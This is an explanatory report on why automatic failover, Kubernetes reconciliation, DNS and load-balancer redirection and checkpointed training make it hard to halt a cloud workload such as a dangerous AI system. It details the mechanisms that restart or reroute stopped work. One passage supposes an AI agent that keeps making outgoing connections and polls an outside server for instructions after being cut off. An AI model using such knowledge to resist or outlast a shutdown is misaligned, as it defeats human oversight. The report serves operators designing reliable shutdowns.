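# Automatic failover and geographic redundancy as obstacles to halting a cloud workload

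## Regions, replicas and what it means to halt a workload

Cloud computing is the supply of computing power and storage over a network, from data centers that a provider runs and many customers share. Machines break and buildings lose power, so providers and their customers keep copies of programs and data in more than one place, which engineers call geographic redundancy. When one place fails, software moves its work or traffic to a healthy one, either automatically or when a person decides to. This is called failover. Banks and hospitals rely on both, but both also make it harder to stop a program on purpose, for instance because it is an AI system that has become dangerous.

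Some operators test their resilience by cutting their own power. In 2014 Facebook turned off one of its data centers, a load of tens of megawatts, for an entire day, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency* (2014). The company, now called Meta, has since run more demanding tests. Its *lights out systems on validating instant power loss readiness* (2026) describes exercises in which engineers cut power to a whole group of data centers without preparing them, and intervene only after a delay modeled on real emergencies. Most of these tests covered storage and databases, not live user traffic, so they are weak evidence about what users would notice.

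The war in the Middle East provided stronger evidence. On 1 March 2026 a drone strike set fire to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in the United Arab Emirates, and the fire department shut off the power supply and the generators. According to AWS's event log (2026), its storage service S3 "continued to operate normally", and customers who ran their applications redundantly across the area's other sites were not affected.

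### Zones, regions and planes

A workload is a program or set of programs doing one job on cloud machines, with the data it needs. It can run on one machine or many thousands. The building that burned belonged to an availability zone, which is one or more data centers with power and networking separate from those of neighboring zones. Zones lie up to about 100 km apart, according to AWS's *Availability Zones*. They are far enough apart that one flood or fire should not hit two of them, but close enough that a program can write the same data to both with a delay of a few milliseconds. A region is a provider's group of several zones in one area, run largely independently of its other regions. TechChannel's *understanding availability zones* counts 123 zones in 39 regions for AWS alone. Meta uses the word "region" for a more compact group of five or six buildings that share power and network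 connections and draw up to 150 megawatts, according to @Scale's *The Evolution of Disaster Recovery at Meta* (2023).

*Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (All Things Distributed, 2018) recounts that Amazon's engineers once considered running a seamless global network without regional borders, in which S3 would have been "one big S3" that customers could read and write from anywhere. They rejected the idea because errors could have spread from region to region. As a result of that choice, AWS does not copy a customer's resources into other regions unless asked. This matters for halting a workload, because one that keeps running after its region stops generally does so because its owner arranged and paid for it.

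Every site is also divided into a control plane and a data plane. The control plane consists of the systems that create, change, move and delete cloud resources. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that to launch a virtual machine, for example, the control plane has to find a physical host with room, attach a network interface and a disk, and issue credentials. The data plane consists of the machines and networks that do the work once it has been set up, including the running virtual machine and the disk it reads.

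Launches of new machines can fail while existing machines keep running. In Tokyo on 11 November 2026, launches failed for about three hours, mostly in one zone, while machines that were already running carried on. In the Emirates, a second zone lost power about seventeen hours after the first. From then on, nobody could launch a machine anywhere in the region, although AWS expected those already running in the third zone to be unaffected. An operator who caused this condition deliberately would be imposing a freeze, which blocks new launches and moves but leaves whatever is already running untouched. Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* presents this separation as a design principle, under which the control plane for AWS's virtual machines can fail or be shut off without affecting the machines in use.

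Deleting a machine is also a control-plane action, so an operator who disables the control plane first loses the ordinary means of stopping whatever is still running. This happened by accident in the first version of Meta's planned regional shutdowns. The orchestrator (the software that starts and stops programs across a region) responded to the same shutdown signal as everything else and went down before it had stopped all the other programs. Meta later changed its control-plane services to ignore power-related shutdown signals.

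### Copies at work, copies on standby

Dropbox, the file-storage company, uses both of the common ways of arranging copies. It keeps the contents of users' files in an active-active system, which serves them from several data centers at the same time. If one site goes offline, the others take on more traffic, and nothing new has to start. It keeps the records about those files in an active-passive system, in which one metropolitan area does the work while another holds a copy on standby, and a failover has to bring the standby into service.

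Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham (2022) report in *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness* that Dropbox wanted active-active for everything, but the effort had stalled by 2017. Much of the difficulty came from state, meaning data that a workload changes as it runs and needs in order to continue. Dropbox had chosen fast writes, so databases in the distant region always lagged the primary by some number of transactions. If the primary region had failed suddenly, those databases would have been out of date. Dropbox's engineers therefore planned for failures they could see coming, in which the primary region is still up but may not be for long.

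A web server that keeps nothing between requests is easy to replace, since any machine with the same program can answer the next request. An AI model answering queries is almost as easy to replace. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, do not change between queries, every replica loads the same file, and a separate database can store a user's earlier messages. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can start another copy. A training run is more like a database, because its weights change at every step. After an interruption, it resumes from its last saved checkpoint, and only in a place that has both the checkpoint and a large enough free cluster.

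Failover is harder for workloads that keep state, but engineers have automated it for them too. When a server holding a primary database at Meta goes down, it stops exchanging regular signals with the replicas. The database software then picks a replica in another region, brings it up to date from transaction logs stored on separately powered machines, and sends all new writes to it. Meta's *power loss siren* (2021) describes this whole sequence as automatic.

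### Three grades of halt

"Shutting down" a workload can mean any of three things. The workload is *cut off* when users cannot reach it, *stopped* when it no longer runs, and *kept stopped* when it cannot start again. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the next.

Disconnecting a data center from the network does not necessarily stop its machines. At 5 p.m. on 18 November 2021, Dropbox staff unplugged the network fiber at all three of the company's San Jose data centers, one after another, and left it unplugged for thirty minutes. Global availability did not change, because engineers had already redirected traffic elsewhere. The procedure did not cut the power, so the San Jose machines presumably continued any work they could do without outside connections. Disconnection may be enough if a workload does harm only through contact with the outside world, but a training run whose data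 and machines are all inside the isolated site could continue uninterrupted.

Meta's regional exercises reach the next grade and show how little it guarantees. In the planned version, engineers first move traffic away, then shut down services until none is running, and then power off the servers. After that they bring everything back. In the unannounced version, a dark region has to restart with millions of services coming up at once and finding one another without help. Meta built a recovery kit for the awkward case in which services that the orchestrator needs are themselves waiting for the orchestrator. For Meta, then, a region that stays down after its power returns is a defect, and engineers have spent years removing the causes. Somebody who merely cut the power to such a site would have stopped the workload until the power came back. (Where the power stays on, orchestrators restart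 killed programs much sooner than that.)

Workloads do sometimes stay stopped, and some of the physical damage in the Gulf was permanent. In early September 2026 the database company MongoDB told customers that their databases in AWS's Bahrain region were not operating and could not be moved elsewhere, and that there was no way to recover data held only there (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026). On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore resources and data hosted exclusively in the first Emirati zone to lose power. In the same notice it wrote that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions, from backups or from data they could still copy, so most of their work had resumed even though the machines in that zone stayed stopped.

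### The argument for stopping every site at once

In 2026, governments debated emergency powers to shut down AI. In July, the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a bill in the US Congress, and in September The Indian Express (2026) reported that California's governor had ordered a study of a kill switch. A common reply was that "There's no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* put it. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* explains that after a data center goes offline, traffic may move to another region, backup environments may activate, and queued tasks may continue to execute.

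1. Important workloads have copies elsewhere, or someone can recreate them elsewhere.
2. Automation does this faster than people can act.
3. So stopping one site does not stop the workload.
4. So all sites must be stopped together, with failover disabled first.

Whether a workload has copies depends on its owner, and owners are less careful than the argument requires. When a facility in Oregon lost power in November 2023, the network company Cloudflare found that it had not enforced its rules for keeping products running through such a loss, as it admitted in *Major data center power failure (again)*. A-Team Insight grants that an order to a data-center operator could work against a workload concentrated in one country. Recreating a workload also takes spare machines. Customers who rushed into the surviving Emirati zones met longer waits and shortages of some machine types. Meta has enough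 spare capacity to absorb the loss of one region, but it plans to switch off features and drop requests if it loses two.

Automated failover is often faster than the people trying to halt a workload. Meta's database software begins its switch as soon as the signals fail, whereas people need time to judge what they are seeing. Axios reports that OpenAI's responders must pause the activity if they cannot identify an alert as a false alarm within thirty minutes. But automation can also fail, as when a failover script at Dropbox crashed halfway through in May 2020 and caused 47 minutes of downtime. Recovery times vary enormously depending on what the owner has paid for.

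A test at one site is also a less reliable guide to the whole workload than it looks. Before the San Jose test, Hardson-Hurley and colleagues rehearsed in Dallas–Fort Worth by unplugging one of two data centers. Dropbox's global availability began to fall because services in the connected building depended on machines in the unplugged one, and the team ended the test after about four minutes. A few weeks later, they moved work off the critical local services before unplugging both buildings, and availability held for the full thirty minutes. Losing half the site had done more damage than losing all of it because the connected building kept receiving work it could not finish.

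The conclusion sets requirements for both the timing and the order of a shutdown, but a shutdown may not need both. If an operator can reliably disable failover and block new launches, it can switch off the sites one at a time over an afternoon. Copies already running will serve users until their site is switched off, but no new ones will appear. If every site is instead switched off at the same moment, failover has no healthy site to send the work to, but the workload could restart when power returns.

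## Orchestrators that restart what has been killed

An orchestrator restarts a killed program because it works from a stored description of what should be running, called the desired state. The most widely used orchestrator is Kubernetes, open-source software that Google released in 2014 and that all the large cloud providers now offer as a service. If an engineer records that three web servers should exist, Kubernetes compares that record with what is running and creates or removes copies until the two match. It keeps comparing them for as long as the record exists. Engineers designed this process, called reconciliation, to recover from crashed programs and broken machines, but it also replaces programs that somebody killed on purpose.

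### From a record to a running program

Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes a cluster as a control plane and worker machines. The worker machines run programs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. A Pod is a group of one or more containers that run together on the same machine. A service that should run all the time usually has a record called a Deployment, which holds a template for the Pod and the number of copies to run. Kubernetes stores these records in a database named etcd, which usually runs on several machines and accepts changes only while a majority of them agree.

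Suppose that a Deployment specifies three copies and one disappears. The repair takes four steps:

1. A controller, which is a program in the control plane that watches one type of record, counts two Pods where there should be three and creates a record for a third.
2. The scheduler chooses a machine with enough free capacity and assigns the Pod to it.
3. The kubelet, an agent on that machine, reads the record and starts the containers.
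4. From then on, the kubelet repeatedly compares the record with the containers on its machine and restarts any that have stopped.

Rackspace's *Introduction to Kubernetes Architecture* describes dozens of controllers, each running such a loop for its own type of record. They coordinate by reading and writing records through a single gateway, the API server. Anyone with permission to change records there can change what the whole cluster runs.

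### A killed container and a dead machine

If an operator logs in to a machine and kills a container's main process, the kubelet restarts it at once. If the process dies again, the kubelet waits 10 seconds before restarting it, and doubles the delay each time after that up to a limit of five minutes, according to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*. The delay resets once the container has run for ten minutes without trouble. An operator who killed the process every time it came back would reach the limit after waiting about five minutes. The process would then run only briefly every five minutes, but the operator would have to keep killing it indefinitely on every machine that had a copy. The owner can lower the limit to as little as one second.

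A Kubernetes Deployment allows only one restart policy, "Always", under which the kubelet restarts a container even if its program exited normally. A program that shuts itself down on request is therefore restarted just as a crashed one is. Batch jobs can use the policy "Never", but according to the Kubernetes documentation, a container may still run again if a kubelet restart or a poor connection to the control plane loses information about what has already run.

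When a whole machine dies, its kubelet dies with it, and the control plane has to replace the lost Pods elsewhere, which takes much longer. Each kubelet sends a heartbeat every ten seconds by updating the timestamp in a small record, which Kubernetes' *Leases* calls a Lease. Nothing on the machine stops when the Lease expires. After 50 seconds without a heartbeat, the control plane marks the machine as unreachable, according to Kubernetes' *Node Status*. Older sources give 40 seconds, and a Red Hat bug report dates the change to version 1.32. The control plane checks machines every five seconds, so it may mark one slightly late.

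It then waits 300 seconds before it evicts the Pods, or orders their removal. Since the last heartbeat may have come up to ten seconds before the failure, eviction begins between 340 and 355 seconds after the machine failed. The controller creates replacements only after eviction begins, so the lost copies are back after about six minutes, or later if the new machine first has to download a large program or model. The other copies keep running in the meantime.

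Owners can change the 300-second wait for each Pod. Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations* gives the example of a program with a lot of local data, whose owner might prefer to wait 6,000 seconds in the hope that the machine comes back. Deleting a virtual machine can shorten the wait and bring replacements sooner than cutting its power would. If the cloud provider reports that the machine no longer exists, the control plane deletes its record and clears away the Pods assigned to it.

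Larger failures slow the process down because the control plane limits the rate of evictions. Kubernetes' *Nodes* gives the default as one machine every ten seconds, even when an entire zone stops responding, so a zone with 300 machines would take 50 minutes to clear. If at least 55% of a zone's machines have failed but some still respond, the rate drops to one machine every 100 seconds, or to zero in clusters of 50 machines or fewer. Evictions also stop if every machine in every zone appears dead, because the control plane has more likely lost its own connection. Kubernetes therefore replaces lost work most reliably when an operator switches off one machine at a time.

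### Changing the record instead of killing the process

An operator with access to the API server has better options than killing processes. The table compares the main ones for a workload that runs as a Deployment.

| Action | What Kubernetes does next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the container | The kubelet restarts it on the same machine | Usually running again within seconds |
| Delete the Pod | The controller creates a replacement, possibly on another machine | Running again as soon as the replacement starts |
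| Scale the Deployment to zero | The controller removes every Pod but keeps the template | Stopped until someone raises the number |
| Delete the Deployment | Kubernetes removes the record and, by default, its Pods | Stopped until someone submits the record again |

Deleting a Pod can briefly raise the number of running copies of a program. Kubernetes gives the program 30 seconds to shut down before killing it, but the controller stops counting the Pod as soon as the shutdown begins, so the replacement may be running before the old copy has exited.

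An operator in a hurry might force the deletion, which removes the Pod's record immediately, without waiting for the machine to confirm that the program has stopped. Kubernetes warns that the program "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely". This is dangerous during a halt because the control plane no longer shows a program that may still be running.

Scaling to zero suits a halt that people may want to reverse, since one command brings the workload back, but for the same reason it gives little protection against somebody restarting the workload without permission. An operator's zero can also be confused with one set by an autoscaler, a controller that adjusts the number of copies to demand. Since version 1.37, Kubernetes (2026) has by default let the autoscaler reduce certain idle workloads to zero and restore them when demand returns. The autoscaler marks the workloads it has reduced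 and leaves alone those that a person has set to zero. But if an operator enters zero for a workload that the autoscaler has already reduced to zero, nothing changes, so the mark presumably stays in place and the workload returns with the next queued task. The operator can avoid this by also deleting the autoscaler's own record.

Another way to keep the workload stopped is to reject attempts to start it. Kubernetes checks new records against admission policies, which can refuse a Pod based on, for example, the program it contains. An administrator could write a policy against a particular workload, but until recently these policies were ordinary records that anyone with enough permission could delete. Version 1.37 turns on support for policies stored in files on the control plane's own disks. According to Kubernetes, these file-based policies apply from the moment the API server starts and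 can prevent changes to the policies stored as ordinary records. A file-based policy would still apply after the control plane restarts, but it would not block the same program under another name unless its author had anticipated that.

### Records above the cluster

Automation above the cluster can undo all of these changes if it keeps its own desired state. The virtual machines in a cluster usually belong to a group whose size the cloud provider maintains, such as a managed instance group on Google Cloud or an Auto Scaling group on AWS. The provider stores the group's target size in its own control plane, and if an operator deletes a machine directly, the provider creates another. By default, the new machine registers itself with the cluster and can receive Pods waiting for space. To remove the machines permanently, the operator has to set the group's target size to zero and, on AWS, its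 minimum size too.

Companies that run many clusters, often in different regions, may use a scheduler that spreads work among them. Karmada, an open-source example, has a control plane and a database separate from those of the clusters it manages. If somebody deletes a Deployment in one cluster, Karmada recreates it from its own record. The operator can also configure Karmada to move copies from a failed cluster to others. A lasting halt therefore requires changing Karmada's record. Destroying Karmada's control plane would leave each cluster running the work it was last assigned, and the operator would then have to stop the clusters one by one.

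The desired state may also be stored outside the cloud. Many engineering teams keep their Kubernetes records as files in a Git repository, often on a service such as GitHub, and use a tool to copy them into the clusters, a practice known as GitOps. Flux re-applies the files at a regular interval, and Argo CD also reverses manual changes if its owner has turned on self-healing. With either tool, an operator who scales a workload to zero in the cluster may see it return within minutes, because the file still specifies the original number of copies.

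Deleting the file may not stop the workload either, because both tools remove a workload whose file is gone only if the owner has enabled pruning. It is safer to keep the file and set the number of copies to zero, or to suspend the tool before changing anything in the cluster. Even then, every engineer who has cloned the repository still has the earlier version that starts the workload.

An operator therefore has to find the highest level at which automation keeps a record of the workload and make the change there, or suspend that automation first. This may be harder than the edit itself, because the cluster, the machine group and the repository can belong to three different teams or companies, each with its own permissions.

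### Machines cut off from the control plane

Changes to the desired state take effect only on machines that can receive them. If a machine loses its connection to the control plane, its kubelet keeps its Pods running and restarts containers that crash. An order to delete those Pods cannot reach the kubelet until the connection returns, so Pods marked for deletion may continue to run, according to the Kubernetes documentation. Meanwhile, after the usual six minutes, the control plane creates replacements on other machines. A workload with three copies could then have four, one of which nobody can stop through Kubernetes.

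If the control plane loses contact with every machine, it evicts nothing and the whole workload keeps running, a property known as static stability. Destroying the control plane therefore only freezes the workload in its running state, and does so imperfectly, because the kubelets still restart crashed containers on their own machines.

Stopping the kubelets does not stop the containers either. They keep running unsupervised, although a container that dies will not be restarted on that machine. Rebooting a machine while it is cut off from the API server stops its ordinary Pods and keeps them from restarting, because the kubelet does not store its list of them on disk and must fetch it from the API server. Until the connection returns, only Pods defined in files on the machine itself will start. An operator inside a data center who has no access to the control plane could use this to stop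 ordinary workloads, provided that the control plane is not in the same building or has also stopped.

### Training runs that resume from checkpoints

After its processes restart, an AI training run must also load its last checkpoint, which contains the model's weights and the other data needed to continue. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modeling the performance of training clusters, distinguishes three levels of automatic recovery. After a software crash, the system restarts the affected processes. If a machine is faulty, the system moves the affected Pods to another machine. In the worst cases, it reschedules the entire job.

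Failures are so common in large training runs that engineers have had to automate restarts. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a run at Meta on about 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, has a failure every 18 minutes. In conventional synchronous training, all the GPUs work in step, so one failure stops them all. A full restart took up to ten minutes, which could leave only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training.

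Several steps account for the delay. Returning all the GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and requesting them again could take five minutes, though keeping a few spares on standby removed most of that. Reconnecting the GPUs took about 200 seconds at full scale, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. The first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. *FFTrainer* (2025), which proposes a faster recovery method, notes that processes cannot load their checkpoints until they have reconnected, and cites a case in which reconnecting took 1,000 seconds with only 2,048 GPUs. Restart times evidently depend as much on software quality as on cluster size.

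Meta responded by dividing the run into replicas, each with a full copy of the model. The replicas train on different data and combine their results after every step. If a GPU fails, only its replica stops. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 98,000 GPUs, divided into 12 replicas in four nearby buildings. When they killed one replica, the run stalled for about three minutes and then continued with 11. When the repaired replica rejoined, the run stalled again for about 100 seconds.

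They put the total stall at three minutes per failure and the share of time spent on training at 80%, but these figures assume two software fixes that they had not yet tested at full scale. The stalls they measured add up to four minutes and 40 seconds, which by the same calculation puts the training share at about 72%.

A run of this kind would be hard to halt by switching off part of it. If the replicas are evenly distributed, one building holds three of the 12, and losing it would probably slow the run by a quarter after a short stall. In smaller experiments on 256 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues removed up to three replicas at once and found no lasting damage to the model. A conventional synchronous run is easier to keep stopped, because it cannot resume until it has its full number of machines or engineers reconfigure it for fewer. Kubernetes has begun to enforce a similar condition for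 workloads that request it. Its gang scheduling feature starts a group of Pods only when there is room for the entire group.

The replicated run depends on a central coordination service. At the start of each step, the replicas report their progress to this service, which determines which of them are up to date. If an operator disabled it, all 12 replicas would presumably stall within a step or so. Salpekar and colleagues do not report trying this.

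Removing the checkpoints would not stop a run in progress. Meta's run writes one to remote storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes, but a recovering replica copies the model's current state directly from the memory of a healthy one. Other systems keep additional copies. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that stores recent changes in the memory of each machine and its peers, and moves complete checkpoints to remote storage in the background. When all the machines lose power, the copies in memory disappear and the run can resume only from remote storage, losing up to about half an hour of work in Meta's case. If nobody has copied the stored checkpoints elsewhere, an operator who has stopped every replica can prevent the run from resuming by revoking access to them, which also keeps them intact for investigators.

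## How DNS and load balancers send traffic away from a dark region

Orchestrators can restart programs, but users get the service back only when their requests reach a running copy. DNS and load balancers redirect those requests, usually within the six minutes or so that Kubernetes needs to replace the programs from a dead machine.

### The path of a request

When someone opens a chatbot at chat.example.com, their device first looks up the numerical IP address for that name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. The query goes to a resolver, a server that an internet provider or a company such as Google runs for many people. If the resolver has no recent answer, it queries the name servers that hold the service's records, then caches the answer, keeping a copy for later requests. The service's owner sets how long resolvers may keep that copy, a limit known as the time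 to live (TTL).

The device sends its request to the IP address, and routers pass it along routes that networks announce to one another. In the data center, a load balancer receives the request and picks a machine to answer it. Engineers can redirect requests by changing the DNS answer, the route or the load balancer's choice.

### Changing the DNS answer

AWS's DNS service, Route 53, lets an owner store two records under one name, a primary and a secondary, that point to different regions. Health checkers around the world send test requests to the primary every 10 or 30 seconds. A web check fails if the checker cannot connect within four seconds or the program does not answer within two seconds of connecting. According to AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 determines whether a health check is healthy*, the primary counts as healthy as long as more than 18% of the checkers can reach it, so that a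 local network fault does not trigger a failover. By default there are 16 checkers, so 14 must lose contact before Route 53 gives out the secondary's address.

DNS failover happens without anyone's approval. AWS's *Creating Disaster Recovery Mechanisms Using Amazon Route 53* explains that the health checks and name servers run on a data plane distributed around the world, while editing a record depends on a control plane in northern Virginia. Freezing that control plane would therefore not stop this kind of failover.

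Barr's *Route 53 Health Check Improvements* (2014) calculates the total delay as the TTL plus the product of the check interval and the number of consecutive failures needed. With the default 30-second interval and three failures, and the 60-second TTL that Barr recommends, the delay is 60 + (30 × 3) = 150 seconds, but other settings give very different delays. AWS's *Values that you specify when you create or update health checks* still lists the same two check intervals as in 2014, and AWS's *Best practices for Amazon Route 53 Application Recovery Controller* describes a TTL of 60 or 120 seconds as a common choice.

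| Seconds between checks | Failures needed | TTL in seconds | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 60 | 70 seconds |
| 10 | 5 | 60 | 110 seconds |
| 30 | 3 | 60 | 150 seconds |
| 30 | 3 | 120 | 210 seconds |
| 30 | 3 | 600 | 11.5 minutes |

The last row uses a TTL of ten minutes, which *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhu, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) reports as the median for popular websites. Shorter settings have drawbacks. A low TTL means more DNS queries, which the owner pays for, and a low failure threshold can trigger a failover when a server is only briefly overloaded.

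The 150-second figure is close to the longest wait for a user whose software obeys the TTL. A single checker takes between 60 and 90 seconds to record three failures, depending on when the region went dark relative to its last check. Since 14 checkers must each record three failures, the switch tends to come near the end of that range. Resolvers can then keep the old address for up to another minute, depending on when they last fetched it. Users therefore return gradually, most of them between 90 and 150 seconds after the failure, although timeouts can add a few seconds.

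Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Traffic Manager, works similarly. Humio's *Traffic Manager Configuration*, a guide for a log-analysis product, gives a delay of two to three minutes, based on 90 seconds of detection and a 60-second TTL. Microsoft's *General availability* (2017) describes faster settings, with checks every 10 seconds, no tolerated failures and a TTL of zero, which would cut the delay to well under a minute.

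Many owners do not let health checks start a failover, because a database has to switch regions before the requests do. AWS offers them a manual switch, and the delay then depends mostly on how quickly somebody decides to use it. Nobody needs to disable the failover during a deliberate halt of such a workload, because it does not start unless somebody uses the switch.

### Clients that keep the old address

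The formula assumes that resolvers and users' devices discard an address when its TTL expires, but some keep it longer. *Measuring TTL Violation of DNS Resolvers at scale* (2023) reports that 8.74% of 8,524 resolvers extended the TTL arbitrarily. Large public resolvers seem to do this less often. In *Public DNS Resolvers Meet Content Delivery Networks* (2025), answers with a TTL above the owner's limit were rare, though the method could miss extensions where the limit was already long.

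Users' own software causes a larger delay. Koch, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PAINTER*, matched DNS queries to later traffic from residential buildings at Columbia University. For one of the three largest clouds, 80% of traffic went to an address at least five minutes after its DNS record had expired. For the other two, 20% did so at least one minute after expiry. About two thirds of this late traffic used connections opened before the record expired. The rest came from new connections that software opened using a saved address.

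These percentages overstate how many users a dark region would strand, because the clouds were working normally at the time. When a region loses power, its open connections break, and most software then tries to reconnect. But software that has saved the old address may keep trying a dead machine. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the median connection made with an expired record began 890 seconds (nearly 15 minutes) after expiry. A failover that takes 150 seconds for most users could take 15 minutes or more for a minority.

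### One address announced from many places

Anycast avoids the caching problem because the address stays the same. Several sites announce the same IP address, and internet routing delivers each request to one of them. *Anycast Performance in Context* (2026) uses the word "catchment" for the users who reach a particular site. When that site withdraws its announcement, routers start sending its catchment's traffic to the remaining sites.

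A message on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2021) describes a company's small sites near users, which regularly test whether they can reach its main data centers. If the test fails, the site's DNS servers stop announcing their shared address, and users' queries go to the next-best site. A site that loses power cannot withdraw its route, but the routers connected to it detect the lost connection and drop the route.

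Zhu and colleagues measured how long the rerouting takes. They announced addresses from test sites in the United States, Europe and Brazil, withdrew them from one site at a time, and sent test messages about every 1.5 seconds to as many as 50,000 machines per site. Half of the machines could reach another site within about ten seconds. Many then switched between sites once or twice more before settling, which can interrupt a long connection. These times are measured from the withdrawal, so they don't include the time needed to detect a real failure.

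They also tested a way to reconnect users who hold an outdated DNS record. Each site normally has its own address, and when one site fails, the others start announcing its address as well as their own. Half of the test machines again reconnected within about ten seconds. If a provider does this, software that ignores TTLs still reaches a live region.

### Load balancers that span regions

A global load balancer receives requests at many locations under one address and chooses a region for them. Google's version sends traffic to the closest healthy region with spare capacity, according to Google Cloud's *External Application Load Balancer overview*. The delay is mostly the time needed to detect the failure, because the load balancer runs its own health checks and neither the DNS answer nor the user's route has to change. If it checks every five seconds and acts after two failures, for instance,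 it would stop sending new requests to a dark region after about ten seconds.

Amazon's content delivery network, CloudFront, can redirect requests without a health check. Arpio, a company that sells disaster-recovery software, explains that CloudFront tries the primary site first for every request and sends the request to a secondary site if that attempt fails. Until the primary site recovers, every request is delayed, but only by the length of one failed attempt.

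Owners can also combine these methods. Google Cloud's *Failover for global external Application Load Balancers* describes a setup in which DNS normally sends all users to the global load balancer, which health checks from three regions monitor. If it fails, DNS sends users to regional load balancers instead. An operator who disabled the global load balancer to cut users off could trigger this DNS failover and find the workload reachable again a few minutes later.

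### Why redirection needs a running copy

All of these methods move requests and leave programs where they are. If the only copy of a chatbot was in the dark region, changing the DNS answer sends its users to a region that can't serve them. If copies run elsewhere, they need spare capacity for the extra requests. For example, if three regions share the load equally and each uses 70% of its capacity, losing one pushes the other two to 105%. This is why AWS advises owners to set up standby capacity in advance. Switching off one region can therefore sometimes cut users off from the whole service, even though the remaining copies are still running.

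Redirection doesn't affect a training run, which serves no user requests. For workloads that do serve users, an operator may want to turn redirection off before switching off a region. On Route 53, the operator can do this by disabling the primary's health check, because Route 53 always treats a disabled check as healthy. The name servers then keep giving out the dark region's address, and users get no answer. Inverting the check, so that healthy counts as unhealthy, would instead send users to the secondary. Disabling checks works best when one region serves all users. If several regions are already serving users, it cuts off only those whom DNS assigns to the dark one.

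AWS's manual failover switches can have safety rules to guard against human error, such as a limit on how many copies of a service may go offline at a time. The system blocks any change that breaks a rule, so an operator using the switches to take every copy offline would first have to remove or override that limit.

### When every target looks unhealthy

If every region fails its health checks, Route 53 treats them all as healthy and chooses among them as usual, according to AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 chooses records when health checking is configured*. If there is only a primary and a secondary, it returns the primary's address. In the same situation, Azure Traffic Manager sends traffic to all targets. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting degraded state on Azure Traffic Manager* explains that this is meant to keep a fault in the checking system from taking down the entire service. Such a fault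 occurred during the AWS outage of October 2025, when health checks failed for working machines.

AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems* describes how overload can lead to the same state. One of three copies fails its checks, the other two take on its traffic, and the extra load makes them fail too. Route 53 then resumes sending requests to all three.

An operator therefore cannot cut users off from a running workload by blocking its health checks everywhere, because requests will continue to arrive. If the programs have stopped, those requests fail, so the fallback does no harm at first. But the name servers are still giving out the workload's addresses, so if someone restarts a copy at one of those addresses, users can reach it immediately.

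Some anycast sites test their own connection to the data centers and withdraw their route announcements if it fails. If all the sites lose contact at once, they all withdraw, and the service becomes unreachable. This happened to Facebook on 4 October 2021, when a faulty command disconnected its data centers. Its DNS servers were still running, but nobody could reach them.

### Withdrawing the name and the routes worldwide

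An operator could bring about the same result deliberately, most simply by deleting the DNS record. Most users would lose access once their resolvers' copies expired. It is better to keep the name servers running and answering that the name does not exist than to switch them off, because resolvers that cannot reach them may reuse expired records. RFC 8767, an internet standard cited in *DS and DNSKEY low TTL experiments* (Špaček, 2023), allows this.

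If northern Virginia goes dark first, Route 53 customers can no longer edit their DNS records. Until editing is restored, their domain names would continue to lead to any copies of the workload in other regions. AWS's *Enabling accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records* describes an optional feature that aims to restore editing within about 60 minutes.

Anyone who has saved the IP address can still connect after the DNS name is deleted, so a thorough operator would withdraw the routes as well. This takes longer than an anycast failover because, with no valid route left, routers try one outdated alternative after another until they run out. Zhu and colleagues studied large internet companies that withdrew addresses announced from a single site. The median withdrawal took about 100 seconds to take full effect, but a tenth took more than 400 seconds and a few took over ten minutes.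 Withdrawing an anycast address from all its sites at once would presumably take about as long.

The operator would also have to find every announcement that covers the address. For 39% of the address blocks Zhu and colleagues examined, the same company announced a larger block containing the smaller one. If only the smaller block is withdrawn, traffic can still enter the company's network through the larger one. Withdrawing the larger block could disconnect many unrelated services.

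Even withdrawing every public name and route only cuts users off. Other programs on the owner's private network may still reach the workload, because they need neither. DataCentreNews UK reports that Google's container service, Cloud Run, offers automatic failover between regions for this internal traffic as well.

The workload can also keep making outgoing connections. An AI agent might fetch web pages, upload code or call another company's service. Cloud machines often make these connections from different addresses than the ones that receive users' requests, so the replies would still arrive. The agent could also keep receiving instructions by checking an outside server every few minutes. To prevent this, the operator has to block outgoing traffic at every site where the workload runs, or stop the machines.

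## Disaster-recovery tiers and how fast work returns

DNS can send users to another region within minutes, but this works only if the owner has already set up a copy of the service there. Some owners keep a full second copy running at all times, while others keep only a backup of their data. They choose between these arrangements by setting two targets.

The recovery time objective (RTO) is the target for how long a service may be down. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the target for how much recent data, measured in time, the owner is willing to lose. Suppose an online shop with an RTO of 30 minutes and an RPO of ten minutes fails at noon and reopens at 12:40 with its records as they stood at 11:55. It missed its RTO because recovery took 40 minutes, but it met its RPO because it lost only five minutes of orders.

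People often confuse an RTO, which is a target, with the time a recovery actually takes. Tutorials Dojo's study guide *AWS Well-Architected Framework* defines RTO as the time a recovery takes, but owners set an RTO before anything has failed, and some never test whether they can meet it. In May 2026 an AWS outage hit the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which ran its main trading systems in a single zone to keep delays short. *AWS Outage May 2026* (2026), a blog post by the database vendor SingleStore, quotes Coinbase's head of platform as admitting that the backup systems "did not work as expected" and that engineers had to carry out the recovery by hand. An RTO of five minutes is therefore only how fast the owner wants the workload back, and an operator needs a measured failover to know how fast it can return.

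### Copying data between regions

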